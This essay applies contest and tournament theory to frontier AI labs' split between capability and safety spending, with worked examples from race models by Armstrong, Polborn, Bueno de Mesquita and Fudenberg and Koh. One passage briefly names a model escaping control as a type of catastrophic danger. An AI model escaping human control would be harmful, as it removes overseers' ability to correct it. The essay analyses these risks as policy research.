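# Contests for top rank and the balance between capability and safety in AI labs

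## How a contest for rank works and what AI labs compete for

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. At the end of 2026, the main American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot are some way behind. Each lab divides compute, staff and time between making its models more able (its capability spending) and making them less likely to cause harm (its safety spending). Delaying a release for testing counts as safety spending because testing takes time. The labs also compete to have the best model, and first place brings customers, capital, talent and prestige. Whether that competition pushes too much of the budget toward capability is a question about incentives, and economists have studied similar questions for decades, mostly about employees, athletes and lobbyists.

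In contest theory, a contest is a competition in which no one gets back the effort they put in, whether or not they win. A tournament is a contest whose rewards depend on the order of finish, not the size of the lead. A sprinter gets the same gold medal for winning by a hundredth of a second as for winning by half a second. Competition among AI labs is only partly a tournament, because a good model earns money even if it ranks third.

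### What labs are ranked on

The most systematic rankings are capability indexes, which combine many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score. The research group Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks, and a model scores higher if it does better on the harder ones. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Five points is a large margin in this field. The newsletter's October issue had listed five models from three companies within three points of one another, with Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the lead at 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In June, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had taken first place out of 198 models with a lead of only one point, 161 to 160.

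The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a second index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. No part of it measures how safe a model is. The closest component, with 5% of the weight, rewards models for not making up answers to factual questions. For this index, most safety spending is therefore unranked work, meaning work that matters but does not count toward a contestant's rank. The firm also puts rank in its headlines. When OpenAI released two new models in November, Artificial Analysis announced them under the title *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

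Users' votes produce a different order. On the website Arena, people compare the answers of AI models and vote for the better one. The votes are blind, and Arena converts them into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The Chinese technology site IT之家 publishes a weekly digest of these rankings, *AI大模型周榜* (2026). For the week of November 16 to 22, it listed three Google models at the top, led by Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on both indexes, came seventh at 1503, and no OpenAI model made the top ten. Yet Fable 5.2 was first in Arena's separate lists for web development and for agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The overall leader also changes quickly. In the first week of September, IT之家 listed an Anthropic model first, two points ahead of another Anthropic model.

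Labs also compete to be first to a milestone. This is the purest form of a contest for rank, because the second to prove a theorem gets little recognition. A recent example is OpenAI's AI-made proof of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question in mathematical physics. According to Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026), physicists whom OpenAI had appointed affirmed the computer-checked version in November.

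With this many lists, several labs can hold first place at once. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split Epoch's index by subject and found that OpenAI's model led in mathematics with a record 170 but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields. The benchmark includes alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, as a field of valuable work alongside chip design and law.

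The rewards for ranking first are harder to measure than the rank itself. Customers who want the most capable model can move to the new leader, investors can read a lead as a sign of future profit, and researchers may prefer to work where the best models are. The size of these rewards and how steeply they fall from first place to second are empirical questions for later. The drop may not be steep, partly because buyers also care about price. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched the company's earlier flagship at about 15% of the cost per task. The top-ranked model may also not be good enough for a given job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong gave the two models at the top of Epoch's index real tasks from Epoch's office, and neither met the standard for an employee.

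### Effort, luck and the prize spread

The standard model of a tournament comes from *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981). The paper explains why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills do not. It argues that the president's salary is a prize that makes all the junior managers work harder for years in the hope of winning it.

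In the simplest version two identical workers compete. Each produces an output equal to effort, μ, plus luck, which neither controls. The one with the higher output receives W₁ and the other W₂, whatever the margin. Effort has a cost C(μ), and each additional unit costs more than the one before. A worker who tries a little harder raises the chance of winning a little, and winning instead of losing is worth W₁ − W₂. This difference is the prize spread. Each worker keeps adding effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in, and when both do so the result is

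C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

C′(μ) is the marginal cost of effort. The term g(0) is the probability density at zero of the difference between the two workers' luck, so it measures how likely their luck is to be nearly equal. If luck has little effect, evenly matched workers usually finish close together, so a bit more effort often changes the winner, and g(0) is high. If luck has a much larger effect than effort, more effort rarely changes the winner, and g(0) is low.

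Suppose the winner gets 1,200 and the loser 200, effort μ costs μ²/2 (so its marginal cost is μ), and each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Then g(0) is 1/(2 × 10 × √π), or about 0.028, and each worker supplies 1,000 × 0.028, or about 28, units of effort. Cutting the first prize to 700 halves the spread, which halves effort to about 14. Adding 500 to both prizes changes nothing, because workers respond only to the spread. Doubling the standard deviation of luck to 20 also halves effort.

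When luck plays a much smaller part, no fixed pair of efforts is stable. At a standard deviation of 5, the formula gives an effort of 56, which costs each worker about 1,590 for an even chance at an extra 1,000. Either worker would do better to stop trying. But if one stops, the other can win with much less effort, and the first then does better by trying again. Lazear and Rosen noted in a footnote that a tournament of this kind works only if chance plays a large enough part.

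The model so far does not imply waste. Lazear and Rosen showed that when employers compete for workers, they choose a spread between prizes that leads workers to increase their effort until any more would burden them more than it would benefit the employer. This makes the tournament as efficient as paying workers for each unit they produce. But the result depends on someone who both chooses the prizes and profits from the output. No employer sets the spread between the first and second AI lab. It results from the separate decisions of customers, investors, recruits and journalists, none of whom has a reason to choose the spread at which labs divide their budgets well.

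### Decisiveness

Later work on contests mostly uses a simpler formula for the chance of winning. If lab i spends x_i, its chance is

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r).

Economists call this a contest success function. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, credit this version to Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which is spending money to win favors instead of to produce anything. The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At r = 0, the contest is a lottery and spending makes no difference. A lab that spends 60 against a rival's 40 wins 60% of the time at r = 1, 69% at r = 2 and 88% at r = 5. As r grows without limit, the highest spender's chance of winning approaches 100%.

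Jia and colleagues explain that Tullock's formula and Lazear and Rosen's model both follow from comparing performances that mix effort with luck. Adding normally distributed luck to effort gives the tournament above, and multiplying effort by luck of another distribution gives Tullock's formula with r. A noisy contest has a low r. The one substantive difference, which Hirshleifer pointed out, is that only the ratio of efforts matters in Tullock's formula, so 60 against 40 is the same as 6 against 4, while the absolute gap matters in the alternative family of formulas. It is not obvious which fits AI better, though a ratio seems more natural in a field where budgets keep multiplying.

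Rankings of AI models are quite noisy. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Epoch now puts the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%, which leaves more than a one-in-four chance that the order is wrong. In Arena's November list, Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over the next model is smaller than its error margin of ten. This noise lowers decisiveness, since a lab that pulls slightly ahead cannot count on the ranking to show it, but people still reward whoever is listed first.

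### Two labs with 100 units each

The following example combines these pieces, and the later arguments all refer back to it. Two identical labs each have 100 units of compute, staff and time. Each lab puts x units into capability and the remainder, s, into safety. The lab that comes first wins a prize P, and the chance of winning follows the contest success function. Apart from the prize, each lab gains v ln x + b ln s. The term v ln x is the lab's benefit from capability regardless of rank, for instance from customers who are happy with the second-best model. The term b ln s is its benefit from safety, such as fewer accidents and more trust. The logarithms represent diminishing returns: going from 10 units to 20 is worth as much as going from 40 to 80.

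P is again a prize spread. If the winner receives 10 and the loser 2, each lab is sure of 2 and they compete for the other 8.

Consider a lab that moves one unit from safety to capability while the two are level. It gives up b/s. It gains v/x directly, and its better chance at the prize is worth rP/(4x). (The 4 appears because each lab's chance of winning is one half, and the pull of the prize is proportional to the chance of winning times the chance of losing, ½ × ½.) The lab stops moving units when gain and loss are equal. As the labs are identical, both stop at the same point:

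x/s = (rP/4 + v)/b.

With P = 8 and r = v = b = 1, the ratio is 3, so each lab spends 75 on capability and 25 on safety.

If the labs decided together, the prize would not affect their choice, because one of them would win it, and its combined value to them would be 8, at any level of spending. They would maximize the remaining terms, v ln x + b ln s, by setting x/s = v/b, so each lab would spend 50 on capability and 50 on safety. When they decide separately, each spends 25 units more on capability, and this excess is the overinvestment in capability. It doesn't improve either lab's chance of winning, which is still one half.

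Both labs would prefer the joint plan, since in the units of the example each gets about 11.8 when both split 50–50 and 11.5 when both split 75–25. But if one lab keeps to 50 and the other goes up to 75, the second lab's chance of winning rises to 60% and its payoff to 12.3, while the first lab's payoff falls to 11.0. Each lab has a reason to break the agreement whether or not it expects the other to keep it.

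Changing one number at a time gives the following results, rounded to whole units per lab.

| Case | Capability and safety, choosing separately | Capability and safety, choosing together | Overinvestment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case (P = 8, r = 1, v = b = 1) | 75 and 25 | 50 and 50 | 25 |
| Half the prize (P = 4) | 67 and 33 | 50 and 50 | 17 |
| Half the decisiveness (r = 0.5) | 67 and 33 | 50 and 50 | 17 |
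| Twice the decisiveness (r = 2) | 83 and 17 | 50 and 50 | 33 |
| Safety worth three times as much to each lab (b = 3) | 50 and 50 | 25 and 75 | 25 |

In this example, halving the prize for first place has the same effect as halving the decisiveness of the ranking, because only the product rP enters the formula. A noisier ranking can therefore substitute for a smaller prize. The last row shows that labs that care more about safety spend more on it, but their spending can remain just as far from what they would choose together. So a lab's split between capability and safety is not enough to tell whether the contest distorts it.

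Adding contestants reduces each lab's overinvestment but raises the total. With five identical labs competing for the same prize of 8, each has one chance in five of winning, the factor of 1/4 becomes 4/25, and each lab spends about 70 on capability instead of 75. Overinvestment per lab falls from 25 to about 20, but the total roughly doubles because five labs are now overinvesting.

All of these numbers are illustrative and come from round values chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not from estimates of what any lab gains or spends. The example also leaves out things that matter. Real budgets are not fixed, and a lab that comes first can raise more money and spend more on everything. Some safety work makes models more useful, which blurs the line between x and s. The 50–50 benchmark suits the two labs but may not suit everybody else. Customers who benefit from better models might want more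 capability than the labs would jointly choose. People exposed to an accident might want much less, because each lab ignores the part of the danger from its speed that falls on others. Economists would call that part a hazard externality, and it comes on top of the 25 units.

People disagree about which parts of the example apply to real labs. Some argue that the contest causes labs to underspend on safety, since a lab that slows down alone loses its rank to a rival. Others answer that rivals can restrain themselves, or that safety benefits a lab enough to justify the spending even in a race. A third group wants to change the prize so that first place is worth less or a lab has to be safe to win it.

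## The case that competing for first place leads labs to underfund safety

Suppose a lab holds back a new model for three months of extra testing and its rivals do not. The lab takes the whole loss of rank, customers and investment from the delay but gets only part of the benefit, because its caution does little to reduce the danger from other labs' models. Its rivals face the same choice, so all the labs can end up testing too little even if none of them is careless.

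Several people who run labs describe their own position this way. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilization will struggle to restrain it at all. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this the bleakest passage of the essay. Amodei also predicted, in lines that Lockwood quotes, that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of AI systems acting on their own, and concluded that the only solution was legislation. In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, and named competition, profit and President Trump's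 opposition as the obstacles. Amodei wanted the labs to set common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with the government's help. Anthropic had already said that the world should have the option of a slowdown or pause, and Felstead (2026) reports that it linked this option to systems for verifying what other labs do.

These statements are poor evidence of how large the effect is. A lab leader who blames the race also excuses the lab's own choices, and none of the statements includes an estimate of how much safety work the race has displaced. But they suggest that the people who set budgets expect to be worse off if they slow down alone, and that expectation, even if mistaken, is enough to keep a lab racing.

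In the two-lab example, doubling either the contest's decisiveness or the prize shifts each lab's split between capability and safety from 75/25 to about 83/17, which cuts the safety budget by a third.

In that example, each lab's safety spending benefits only the lab itself. But the people who hold this position worry mostly about an accident that would ruin everybody, including rival labs. Three models of AI races explain why even that danger might not make labs careful.

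### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest of these models, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. If the winner chose 0.7, the project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

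Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here e measures how much a team minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues call it "enmity", but it need not involve hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at e = 0.4 a firm regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster, and that e may be low simply because arriving first brings little advantage. In tournament terms, e is the prize spread when there is no disaster.

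The result depends on what the teams know about one another's progress. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. One team might then lower its safety by a small amount, ε, from the level all the teams share.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e × s, the prize spread times the chance that the project succeeds, so the team gains εes/μ.
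- If it would have won anyway, it now has an extra chance ε of causing a disaster. It wins one time in n, so this costs it ε/n.

The team stops cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en).

When μ, the spread of the teams' capabilities, and e, how much they mind losing, both equal 1, two competing teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the probability is 80%. If teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), a race between two teams is completely safe, and a race among five has a 60% chance of disaster. Teams also choose more safety when μ is larger, because a small cut in safety rarely changes who wins when capabilities differ widely. When μ is close to zero, capability hardly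 matters and teams take no precautions. For two teams, 1/μ is the same quantity as g(0) in Lazear and Rosen's tournament.

Adding teams weakens each team's incentive to be careful, because its own safety level matters only if it wins. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning expects its own low safety to hurt it only one time in five, since otherwise another team's safety determines the outcome. The gain from cutting safety does not shrink in the same way, because a small cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ however many rivals it has.

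If the teams could decide together, they would all choose complete safety. The model therefore shows the effect of competition clearly, but only because its assumptions make competition responsible for all the risk. Safety has no downside for a team except slowing it in the race, and nobody gains from having AI sooner. In the two-lab example, v, the value of capability apart from rank, would be zero. People who want better medicines or cheaper software would accept some danger to get them earlier, and the contest would then account for only part of the risk.

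### Why the most reckless lab sets the level for everyone

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI built decides the race. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that every lab ends up with a working technology and competes with what it has built. This assumption is closer to the present market, in which several companies sell models of nearly equal ability.

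Polborn opens with the worry among wartime physicists that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody knew whether there was an explosive yield at which this would happen, but if there was, it was the same for the Americans and the Germans. In Polborn's model, each lab chooses x, which measures how loosely it restricts its technology. A higher x makes the technology stronger and more dangerous. As with the bomb, there may be a critical level that is the same for every lab, and if any lab reaches it, all of them suffer a catastrophe. The danger to everyone therefore depends on the loosest lab. F(x) is the probability that a technology at level x causes the catastrophe.

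If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete under Tullock's formula, with x in place of effort and r as decisiveness. (Polborn writes α for r.) A lab receives π if it wins, 0 if it survives but loses, and −1 in a catastrophe. So π is the value of the prize relative to the loss from catastrophe. At π = 0.1, a lab cares ten times as much about avoiding catastrophe as about winning.

A lab with tighter restrictions than a rival can loosen them and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger, because the rival's looser technology already determines how great the danger is. It therefore keeps loosening them until it matches the rival. The same reasoning applies to every lab with tighter restrictions than the loosest lab, so in any equilibrium (a set of choices that no lab would want to change on its own) they all have the same level of restrictions. A cautious lab would lower its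 own chance of winning without protecting anyone.

Once all the labs are level, none wants to tighten, but one may want to loosen further. The lab with the highest π is the most tempted, and the others match whatever it does. So if four labs have π = 0.01 and a fifth has π = 0.5, all five end up exactly where they would if every lab had π = 0.5. Hiring more responsible people at four of the five labs would therefore not change the outcome.

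It remains to find how far the most reckless lab goes. With N labs at the same level, loosening by 1% raises its chance of winning by r × (N−1)/N² percentage points, which is a quarter of a point for two labs at r = 1. The gain is worth π times that. But loosening also lowers the probability of survival by some percentage, ε(x), which Polborn calls the survival elasticity. If a 1% increase in x cuts survival from 60% to 58.8%, for instance, the elasticity is 2. A lab that does not survive loses 1 plus its expected share of the prize, π/N. A level x below the maximum can therefore last only if

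(N−1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × r ≤ ε(x).

Since r multiplies the whole left side, a sufficiently decisive contest breaks the condition at every level of restriction, however small the prize is, and the labs drop all restrictions. Each small loosening of restrictions looks worthwhile to a lab because it adds little danger and greatly improves the lab's odds against an equal rival. But the rival does the same, so the odds return to even while the added danger remains.

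Polborn considers a case where the probability of catastrophe rises linearly with x. For two labs with π = 0.1, the formula gives a probability of about 7% at r = 3 and 42% at r = 30. At r = 30, each lab's expected payoff is about −0.39, and both would be far better off without the contest. Under very tight restrictions, each lab's payoff would be close to 0.05, and even a lab certain to lose in a safe world would get 0.

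The more extreme figure holds only if the contest is very decisive. At r = 30, a lab whose technology is 5% stronger than its rival's wins 81% of the time, compared with 54% at r = 3. Capability rankings of AI models are too noisy for the higher value to be an obvious choice. Polborn also assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing, and grants that the labs would stop short of complete recklessness if it cost enough. This caveat matters for training larger models, which is expensive, but much less for skipping a test or removing a safeguard, which usually saves money.

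Polborn's figures describe the model's safest equilibrium, following Hirshleifer's argument that players in this position would naturally settle on the best one available. This assumption favors the labs, because complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too. A lab gains nothing by holding back when all the others have dropped their restrictions.

### Racing toward something with negative expected value

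Polborn returned to the subject a year later with two co-authors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Unlike in the earlier model, firms must divide limited resources between speed and safety, as the labs do in the two-lab example. Speed makes a firm more likely to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Safety lowers the probability of what the economists call doom, but delays AGI. As more firms enter, each gives a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

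When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that reaches it. An example with round numbers, which are not from the paper, shows why this is rational. Suppose that if all goes well, the firm that builds AGI first gains 10 and the others gain nothing, but if there is a disaster, every firm loses 10, no matter which one caused it.

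| Probability of disaster | Expected value if the firm wins | Expected value if a rival wins | Gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | −3 | 7 |
| 50% | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 60% | −2 | −6 | 4 |

With few firms, the probability of disaster is 30% and winning is worthwhile. As more firms enter and safety shares fall, the probability rises. In this example, the number of firms becomes critical when the probability reaches 50%. Past that point, every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but no firm can choose that outcome because its rivals will carry on without it. It can only choose between a chance at a payoff of −2 and a certain payoff of −6. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

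Firms race both above and below the critical number, but above it they would all be better off without the race.

A worse disaster does not necessarily deter them either. If the loss from a disaster were 20 instead of 10, winning at a 60% risk would be worth −8 and a rival's victory −12, so the gain from winning would still be 4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race as a decision about when to invest under uncertainty and reaches a similar result. It derives a "suicide region", a range of conditions where firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. This region grows as the potential damage increases.

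This reasoning is weakest where it assumes that the danger stays the same whatever one firm does. That is reasonable for a small firm among many. But with only a few labs at the frontier, one that withdrew might noticeably reduce the pressure on the rest. If so, the table overstates the reasons to stay. A lab that believes it is more careful than its rivals, however, has an even stronger reason to race. If its own AGI would carry a 20% risk and a rival's 60%, winning is worth 6 and losing −6. Several labs can believe this at once, though they can't all be right.

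The model offers an explanation for why executives who warn about AI also build it as fast as they can and ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that a firm may support rules for the whole industry because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Amodei's call for legislation fits this account, but such calls do not confirm the model, because they are equally consistent with established firms wanting rules that burden newcomers.

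According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on if the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, the extra resources can reduce the danger because part of them goes to safety.

All of this assumes that being early is an advantage. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too soon, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's mistakes, and then too few of them enter. Competition therefore leads labs to hurry only when the advantage of being first outweighs the benefit of learning from a rival's accidents.

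### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

Researchers who model the race disagree about whether adding competitors makes it riskier. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that it does, and Armstrong and colleagues find the same in most cases. But Polborn concluded in 2025 that the race is most dangerous with two rivals and that each additional one makes it safer. The answer matters for policy, because the first view supports mergers between labs, while Polborn's implies that having many labs does no harm.

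Polborn's result follows from the condition above. The number of labs enters its left side only through the factor

(N−1)/(N² + Nπ).

For two labs this is 1/(4 + 2π), and for three it is 2/(9 + 3π). The first fraction is larger when 9 + 3π is greater than 8 + 4π, which is true when π is below 1. Two rivals are therefore more reckless than three only if the prize is worth less than the loss from catastrophe. By the same method, three are more reckless than four if π is below 5, and four more than five if π is below 11. The table below gives the probability of catastrophe in Polborn's straight-line case with r = 3.

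| Prize relative to the loss from catastrophe (π) | 2 labs | 3 labs | 4 labs | 5 labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 31.0% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 47.4% | 50.0% | 49.1% | 47.4% |
| 10 | 55.6% | 60.6% | 61.6% | 61.5% |

The number of labs matters much less here than the size of the prize. Going from two labs to five changes the probability by at most about six percentage points, while raising π from 0.1 to 3 adds at least 40.

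Polborn considers π < 1 a mild assumption. A lab with π = 1 would be indifferent between surviving as a loser and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe, and few people would accept that bet. This argument is persuasive for a person whose life is at stake, but less so for a company. A heavily indebted lab that would go bankrupt if it lost the race has little more to lose from a catastrophe, so its π could be far above 1.

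The two older models can be put on the same scale. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, winning is worth e more than losing, and losing is worth 1 − e more than disaster, so π equals e/(1 − e). An enmity of 0.5 corresponds to π = 1, and an enmity of 1 to an infinitely large π. But the size of the prize cannot fully explain the disagreement. When no team knows any team's capability, and there are enough teams for any of them to cut safety, s = μ/(en) falls as more teams join, even if e is below 0.5.

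More importantly, the models differ on whose carelessness can cause the disaster. In Polborn's model, a lab that goes further than the rest endangers itself whether it wins or loses. Polborn writes that "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die." As rivals join, going further improves the lab's odds of winning by less, but the danger to itself does not shrink. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, so the more likely a team is to lose, the less weight it gives to the danger from its own carelessness.

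Changing that one assumption in Polborn's model reverses the result. If only the winner's technology can cause the catastrophe, the condition becomes

(N−1)/N × π/(1 + π) × r ≤ ε(x),

and the left side grows with every additional lab, whatever the size of the prize. In the straight-line case with π = 0.1 and r = 3, the probability of catastrophe is 12% with two labs, 15% with three and 18% with five.

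Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also treat resources differently from Polborn. They hold the industry's total resources fixed, so when there are more firms, each is smaller, and a larger share of the total goes to speed. In Polborn's model, restraint uses no resources, and a newcomer takes none from the existing labs.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) helps connect these results with a model in which each lab has its own compute and its own risk of causing a catastrophe, and the risks add up. If the risk a lab creates at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs, the pull of the prize on each lab changes with N in the same way as Polborn's factor, except that π now compares the prize with what a surviving lab keeps even if it loses. At π = 3, the pull is strongest with three labs, as in the third row of the table. Yet in the cases Gan calculated,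 from one lab to five, total risk rose with each added lab. Adding labs can make the industry more dangerous even as each lab becomes less reckless, because more labs could cause a catastrophe. The five-lab version of the two-lab example likewise had less overinvestment per lab but more in total.

Armstrong and colleagues found one case in which adding teams can make disaster less likely. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams choose low safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, where capability counts for much more than risk-taking, going from two teams to five cuts the probability of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. At μ = 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%.

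The right assumption for AI depends on the type of danger. A single threshold, like the ignition of the atmosphere, describes a flaw shared by every lab's methods, such as if any model above a certain ability would escape control. Separate risks that add up better describe accidents caused by one lab's own mistakes, such as poor monitoring or failing to prevent a model's theft. AI labs probably face both kinds. Polborn's reassuring result holds only if the first kind dominates and the prize is small, so another close rival is more likely to add danger than to remove it.

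The first rival adds the most risk in both Polborn's model and Armstrong and colleagues'. A developer without competitors has no reason to give up any safety in either model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with μ = 1 and e = 1, a second team raises the probability of disaster from zero to 50%, and a third raises it only to 67%. In Polborn's model with π = 0.1 and r = 3, a second lab raises the probability from zero to 6.7%, and a third lowers it slightly. Mergers that leave two labs in a close race would therefore preserve most of the danger that competition creates in these models.

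## The case that rival labs can restrain themselves or gain from safety

In most of the models above, each lab makes one decision and cannot respond to what its rivals do. Real labs revise their plans constantly and can see what other labs release. They also sell to customers who may prefer a safe product, and some may be too far behind to hope for first place. Each of these points supports an argument that competition harms safety less than the models suggest.

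### When a shared danger restrains both sides

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that a pause would be very hard to enforce. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to distinguish two cases. If the danger is small compared with the profit from further development, a lab continues whatever its rival does. If the danger is large, the lab prefers to stop as long as its rival stops too, and the difficulty is getting both to stop together.

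Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would restrain themselves without a government. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, meaning the state of safety research and society's preparedness, improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that neither firm controls. A disaster can strike only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the safety level, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's full-speed development makes its own profit grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at the smaller rate β.

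The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as safety does. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1−g)(α−β), but they face a hazard λ. If the hazard rises during the race, λ is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Both firms therefore prefer pacing when λ is above (1−g)(α−β).

Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless. If the firm slows down, it avoids danger until the rival catches up, because only the more advanced firm's capability creates danger. But it gives up (1−g)α in profit growth, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if λ is above (1−g)α.

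Only racing is stable below the lower of these two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable between them, and only pacing is stable above the upper one.

In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the firms discount the future at a rate of 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. One firm starts exactly at the safety level and its rival starts 0.1 behind. The table shows the value of the leader's future per unit of its current profit. The racing and slowing-alone figures at a hazard of 0.9 are from the paper, and the others follow from its formulas.

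| Hazard λ | Leader slows, and rival slows after catching up | Both race | Leader slows, but rival keeps racing | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.370 | 0.417 | 0.379 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.370 | 0.345 | 0.340 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.322 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, the leader does best if both firms slow down, but it would rather race than slow down alone. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both firms can keep to the slower pace because each knows that if it races, its rival will race too, leaving both worse off.

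Greater danger, more patient firms and faster safety progress all make pacing easier to sustain. But faster safety progress does not always remove the risk of a race. If the danger rises gradually as capability pulls ahead of safety, a higher g reduces the gain from racing, but it also reduces the danger because capability pulls ahead more slowly. With the example's values of α, β and the discount rate, racing remains stable at every g below 1 if the hazard rises by no more than 4 for each unit of capability above the safety level. If the danger instead jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes safety, a higher g reduces the gain from racing without reducing the hazard, so fast enough safety progress rules out the race.

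In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster needed to restrain an AI lab depends on how fast its profits grow. Suppose that full-speed development would double a lab's profits every year if its rival stood still, that a rival's full-speed development cancels half of this growth rate, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Pacing is then possible only if racing carries a constant risk of disaster of at least 16% a year, and racing remains stable up to 29% a year. These risks are very high, but the firms in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about harm to others.

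A firm whose capability is already far above the safety level would have to pause for a long time before safety caught up, and would face danger throughout the pause. If the gap is large enough, the firm prefers to keep racing. An agreement to pace development is therefore easier to reach before capability gets far ahead of safety.

### Whether the danger cancels out

*Racing to Ruin* and its successor both treat a shared disaster as a reason for restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two states racing to build AGI, comes to the opposite conclusion. Suppose AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs I, it turns out safe with probability π, and a disaster costs each side D. The two sides' expected payoffs are

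Leader: πV − (1−π)D − I

Follower: −(1−π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1−π)D, is in both lines, so it again does not affect the choice between leading and following. The state deploys when V exceeds I/π. With I = 12 and π = 0.6, the threshold is 20, whether D is 100 or 1,000.

In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds its fire can expect to survive if the other side does the same. Its payoff from waiting is roughly zero, and the threshold for striking first becomes (I + (1−π)D)/π. With the same numbers, a worse disaster does deter a first strike, because the threshold rises from about 87 when D is 100 to about 687 when D is 1,000.

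Which account applies depends on whether one side's restraint can lead the other to hold back. In the preemption model, somebody is about to deploy, one deployment ends the game, and a state that waits faces the same danger as one that goes first. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, so if one slows down, its rival may too. Even in their model, a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will also race unless the hazard is above the upper cutoff. The preemption model starts from that pessimistic expectation.

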